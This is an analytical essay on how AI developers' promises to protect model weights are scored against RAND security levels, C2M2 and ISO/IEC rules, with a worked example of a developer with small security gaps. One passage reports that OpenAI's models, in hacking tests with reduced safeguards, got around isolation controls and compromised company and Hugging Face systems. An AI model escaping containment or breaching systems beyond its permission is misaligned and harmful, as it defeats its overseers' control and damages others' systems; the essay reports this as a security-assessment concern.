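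The second row matters most because Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher who uses those systems every day would therefore count as sophisticated. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as syndicates.

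A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. This could explain why the reviewers chose the phrase "just below", although nobody has said so publicly. The comparison covers only the protection Anthropic promises. Several of its safeguards would hinder a dishonest employee, including a rule that a second person must approve requests for access to the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they would be enough.

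Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and described the change as a minor revision. To its credit, the company made the change publicly. But an assessor checking Anthropic against its own standard could have recorded "unmet" before the amendment and "met" after it, even if the safeguards had not changed.

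The definition also leaves it unclear whether a technician at a cloud company who can touch the machines, but has no permission to read the weights, counts as having access to a system that processes weights. If so, Anthropic makes no promise about the technician. If not, ASL-3 is supposed to stop them. Anthropic's models run on several companies' clouds, so the question could apply to many people.

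Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the same main exclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of it on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the attackers in scope as cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

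Anthropic and its critics largely agree about state attackers, so if they disagree about the rating, it must be over SL3 itself or how the reviewers reached their conclusion.

### Ten safeguards with no percentages

Anthropic also describes ten of its safeguards for weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, hardware security keys, a list of approved software for employees' devices, and a block on saving weights outside approved storage. The selection is sensible, and several of the ten resemble measures on RAND's lists. But an assessor could not grade any of them from the February description, because Anthropic doesn't say how widely it applies them.

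The report gives coverage figures elsewhere. An automated supervisor that looks for harmful actions by Anthropic's coding agent ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees, so readers can tell that the monitoring was partial. The statement that Anthropic uses hardware keys includes no such figure, so it could describe 100 percent of accounts or 90 percent.

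The strength of a safeguard is also hard to judge. Anthropic says its bandwidth limits make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't give the maximum speed allowed, so an assessor can't tell how much delay the limits add.

Anthropic does give a number for one practice, requiring staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour so that a thief with stolen credentials has less time to use them. RAND's SL2 rule for people who work with weights is much stricter, allowing only a short period between checks, such as 60 seconds. The two rules may apply to different logins, and Anthropic may have a tighter rule for the weights themselves. If it doesn't, a strict assessor would probably judge the SL2 measure unmet, while a C2M2 group might call it "largely implemented".

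By August, Anthropic had attached caveats to at least some of these safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the public version of the report has redactions in the caveats to six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six. There is a good security reason for this, since knowing which safeguard has an exception would help a thief. But anyone who grades Anthropic from public documents has to guess whether a hidden caveat covers, for example, three old accounts or half the company's machines.

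Anthropic expects the job to get harder. The August report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, gives three reasons:

- New computing capacity keeps arriving from suppliers whose security varies.
- Models are improving faster than defences.
- Theft becomes more attractive as developers close off the easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers.

If a company limits bandwidth on all three of its computing clusters and then rents a fourth without a limit, its coverage drops from 100 percent to 75 percent even though nobody removed a safeguard. When a company is growing quickly, last year's score may therefore be out of date, whether it was "met" or "largely implemented".

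### Promising a goal instead of a list

Anthropic used to define its safety levels by general goals and specific lists of required controls. It has since dropped the lists, which it found "overly rigid". In its February report, the company says it has "attempted to broadly align" its security with established frameworks such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

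Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly calls for security "generally aligned" with particular RAND levels. The company explains that it means aligned with RAND's goals, not with the benchmark measures. This is a reasonable use of RAND's scheme, which allows other ways of reaching a goal.

But outsiders can hardly check whether a company has reached the goals. The word "generally" weakens the promise further, since a company could miss several measures and still fairly call itself generally aligned. To keep this flexibility and still be checkable, a developer would need to publish, or at least show an auditor, which RAND measures it has replaced and what it does instead.

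OpenAI's recent *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and others who run or use AI models, to "secure the systems they control". That phrase doesn't specify an attacker or a level of security, and a rule based on it would need both before a regulator could score anyone against it.

The same document reports that, during internal tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. This was a failure to contain a model, not a theft of weights, and RAND's five classes of attacker are all human. Still, an assessor who had only confirmed that the isolation controls existed might have recorded them as met before they failed.

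Companies might leave some of this work unfinished because it could slow the development of models. According to Mehta, Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. A company might stop at 90 percent on purpose, because the last 10 percent are the researchers who would lose the most time. The developer would bear the delay itself, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. This is presumably why Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be "required to do a lot more".

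### Grades from public documents

Two organisations regularly grade AI developers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well they manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives them letter grades for safety. Both ratings rely mainly on public material and cover far more than security, so weight protection is a small part of either result. A developer could improve its overall grade by publishing a better policy on whistleblowers without making its weights any harder to steal.

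Grading from public material also favours what a company has written down. A grader can credit a developer for publishing a good description of an insider-threat programme, but can't see whether anyone runs the programme. These grades are therefore closest to HITRUST's scores for policy and procedure. They are useful for comparing what companies are willing to promise, but are poor evidence about whether a company is at SL3.

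An assessor with inside access would need a list of controls to check, and the SL5 Standard of 2026 now provides one for the top level, with 43 controls in 10 families. If "met" means complete, a developer with 42 finished controls has not reached SL5, but under C2M2's pass mark a developer could reach it with all 43 "largely implemented" and none complete. The stricter rule suits SL5 better because the attackers this level should stop can spend years looking for the one incomplete control.

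### Confidence is a separate question

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers and sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which are easy to confuse with the scoring systems above. The levels measure how far a reader can trust an audit's findings, rather than how much of a practice is in place. They rise from audits of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

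A worse finding can come with higher confidence. An auditor who searched a company's whole network might report with high confidence that it keeps only 19 of its 20 copies of the weights in approved storage. A reviewer who had read only another company's policy might report with low confidence that it keeps all its copies there. The first company's finding is worse, but its customers know more about their risk.

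Access matters even for a simple fraction such as 19 of 20 copies. The company can usually supply the 19, but someone has to check that the total is 20. An auditor who takes the total from the company's own inventory can't discover a copy that the inventory omits.

Anthropic's complaint about the December reviews concerns confidence. The phrase "at or just below" may also have mixed up how secure a company is with how sure the reviewer is, since a reviewer might choose it either when sure that the company is slightly short of SL3 or when unable to tell whether it is short. Two separate statements would have avoided this, for example "SL3 not met" and "based on interviews and public documents".

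### One developer under three rules

To see how much the choice of scoring rule can matter, suppose a developer has done everything RAND asks for up to SL3 except finish four practices. It keeps 19 of its 20 copies of the weights in a controlled store, but the other is on a server that a researcher set up for an experiment. It requires hardware keys on 970 of its 1,000 accounts and limits outgoing bandwidth on three of its four computing clusters. It has written an insider-threat programme but hasn't started running it.

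The table scores each practice in three ways. The C2M2 scores are based on the assumption that each of the first three practices needs one more action. The ISO/IEC scores apply the standard's percentage bands to coverage, although the bands are meant for process attributes.

| Practice | In place | Met or unmet | C2M2 grade | ISO/IEC band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the controlled store | 95% | Unmet | Largely | Fully |
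| Hardware keys | 97% | Unmet | Largely | Fully |
| Bandwidth limits | 75% | Unmet | Largely | Largely |
| Insider-threat programme | Written, not running | Unmet | Not | Not |
| **Result** | | **0 of 4 met** | **3 of 4 performed, level not held** | **Level not held** |

The developer fails under all three rules. It appears to have done nothing under the first, and to be only one practice short of passing under the other two. A simple average of the coverage figures, with the programme at zero, would be 67 percent, which falls in the "largely achieved" band even though the company has no working defence against its own staff.

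Now suppose the developer starts the programme and it runs exactly as written. Nothing else changes.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met or unmet | 0 of 4 met | 1 of 4 met |
| C2M2 | 3 of 4 performed, level not held | 4 of 4 performed, level held |
| ISO/IEC | Level not held | Level held |
| Average coverage | 67% | 92% |

Under two of the rules, a developer now passes with a copy of its weights on an uncontrolled server. The ISO/IEC rule would later require it to finish one of its three remaining jobs, limiting all four clusters, because a process must be "fully achieved" on one level before it can hold the next, and limiting only three would leave it below the required 85 percent. But the practices covering the stray copy and the 30 accounts without keys are already in the "fully achieved" band. On percentages alone, both would still get that grade with two stray copies and 149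 accounts without keys. A careful assessor could refuse the grade, since its written definition rules out significant weaknesses.

The three rules also lead to very different RAND levels. RAND's SL2 rules already apply to every copy of the weights and require hardware keys for everyone who works with them. If the stray copy breaks the storage rules, or any of the 30 accounts belongs to someone who works with the weights, the developer fails SL2 and on a strict reading is only at SL1, both before and after the programme starts. An assessor who accepts "largely implemented" could just as honestly put the developer just below SL3 before the programme starts and at SL3 afterwards.

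#### What the regulator and the board would learn

A regulator that received only the met-or-unmet result would know that the developer still had work to do, both before and after the change, but not that the work was small. It might treat the developer like one with no safeguards at all. A regulator that received only the C2M2 or ISO/IEC level would probably end its review once the programme started. C2M2's software would not show it that work remained, because the software's list of gaps leaves out every practice graded "largely".

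For the board, the C2M2 grades would have been most helpful before the programme started, because they showed where to spend money: three practices were nearly finished and one was missing. Afterwards, the same grades would give the board little reason to spend more. The met-or-unmet count would show that three practices remained unmet, but not that someone could probably meet one of them in an afternoon by moving a single copy of the weights. The directors would learn that only from the raw facts, which are one copy, 30 accounts and one cluster.

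#### What the attacker would learn

A thief would learn little from reading that the developer was at SL3, or just below it. Published grades for each practice would help the thief more, since a grade of "largely implemented" for bandwidth limits suggests that some part of the network has none, and the raw facts would help most. A regulator and a board need those facts, but there is no good reason to publish them while the gaps are open.

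The new programme makes theft riskier for a dishonest employee but does nothing to stop an outsider. Two of the three rules have gone from fail to pass, yet a thief who tries ten accounts at random still has a 26 percent chance of finding one without a key.

How useful an account without a key is to a thief depends on whether it can reach the stray copy and whether that copy is on the cluster without a bandwidth limit, and none of the rules records either. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 accounts can reach the copy and that the 30 accounts without keys are a random selection. The chance that at least one of the 50 has no key is about 79 percent. If the copy is equally likely to be on any of the four clusters, the chance that it is on the one without a bandwidth limit is one in four. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 20 percent that a thief could log in without a key, open the copy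 and download it at full speed. If only five accounts could reach the copy, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

The real chance is probably higher than these figures, because gaps tend to occur together. A researcher setting up a server in a hurry may well use a new cluster that nobody has finished configuring and log in with a temporary account that has no key.

The developer could close this route by moving the stray copy into the controlled store. This may be the cheapest of the three remaining jobs and is surely one of the most valuable. It would raise the met-or-unmet count from one to two and the C2M2 grade from "largely" to "fully", but the C2M2 level would stay the same. The ISO/IEC band would not change either, because the practice was already "fully achieved".
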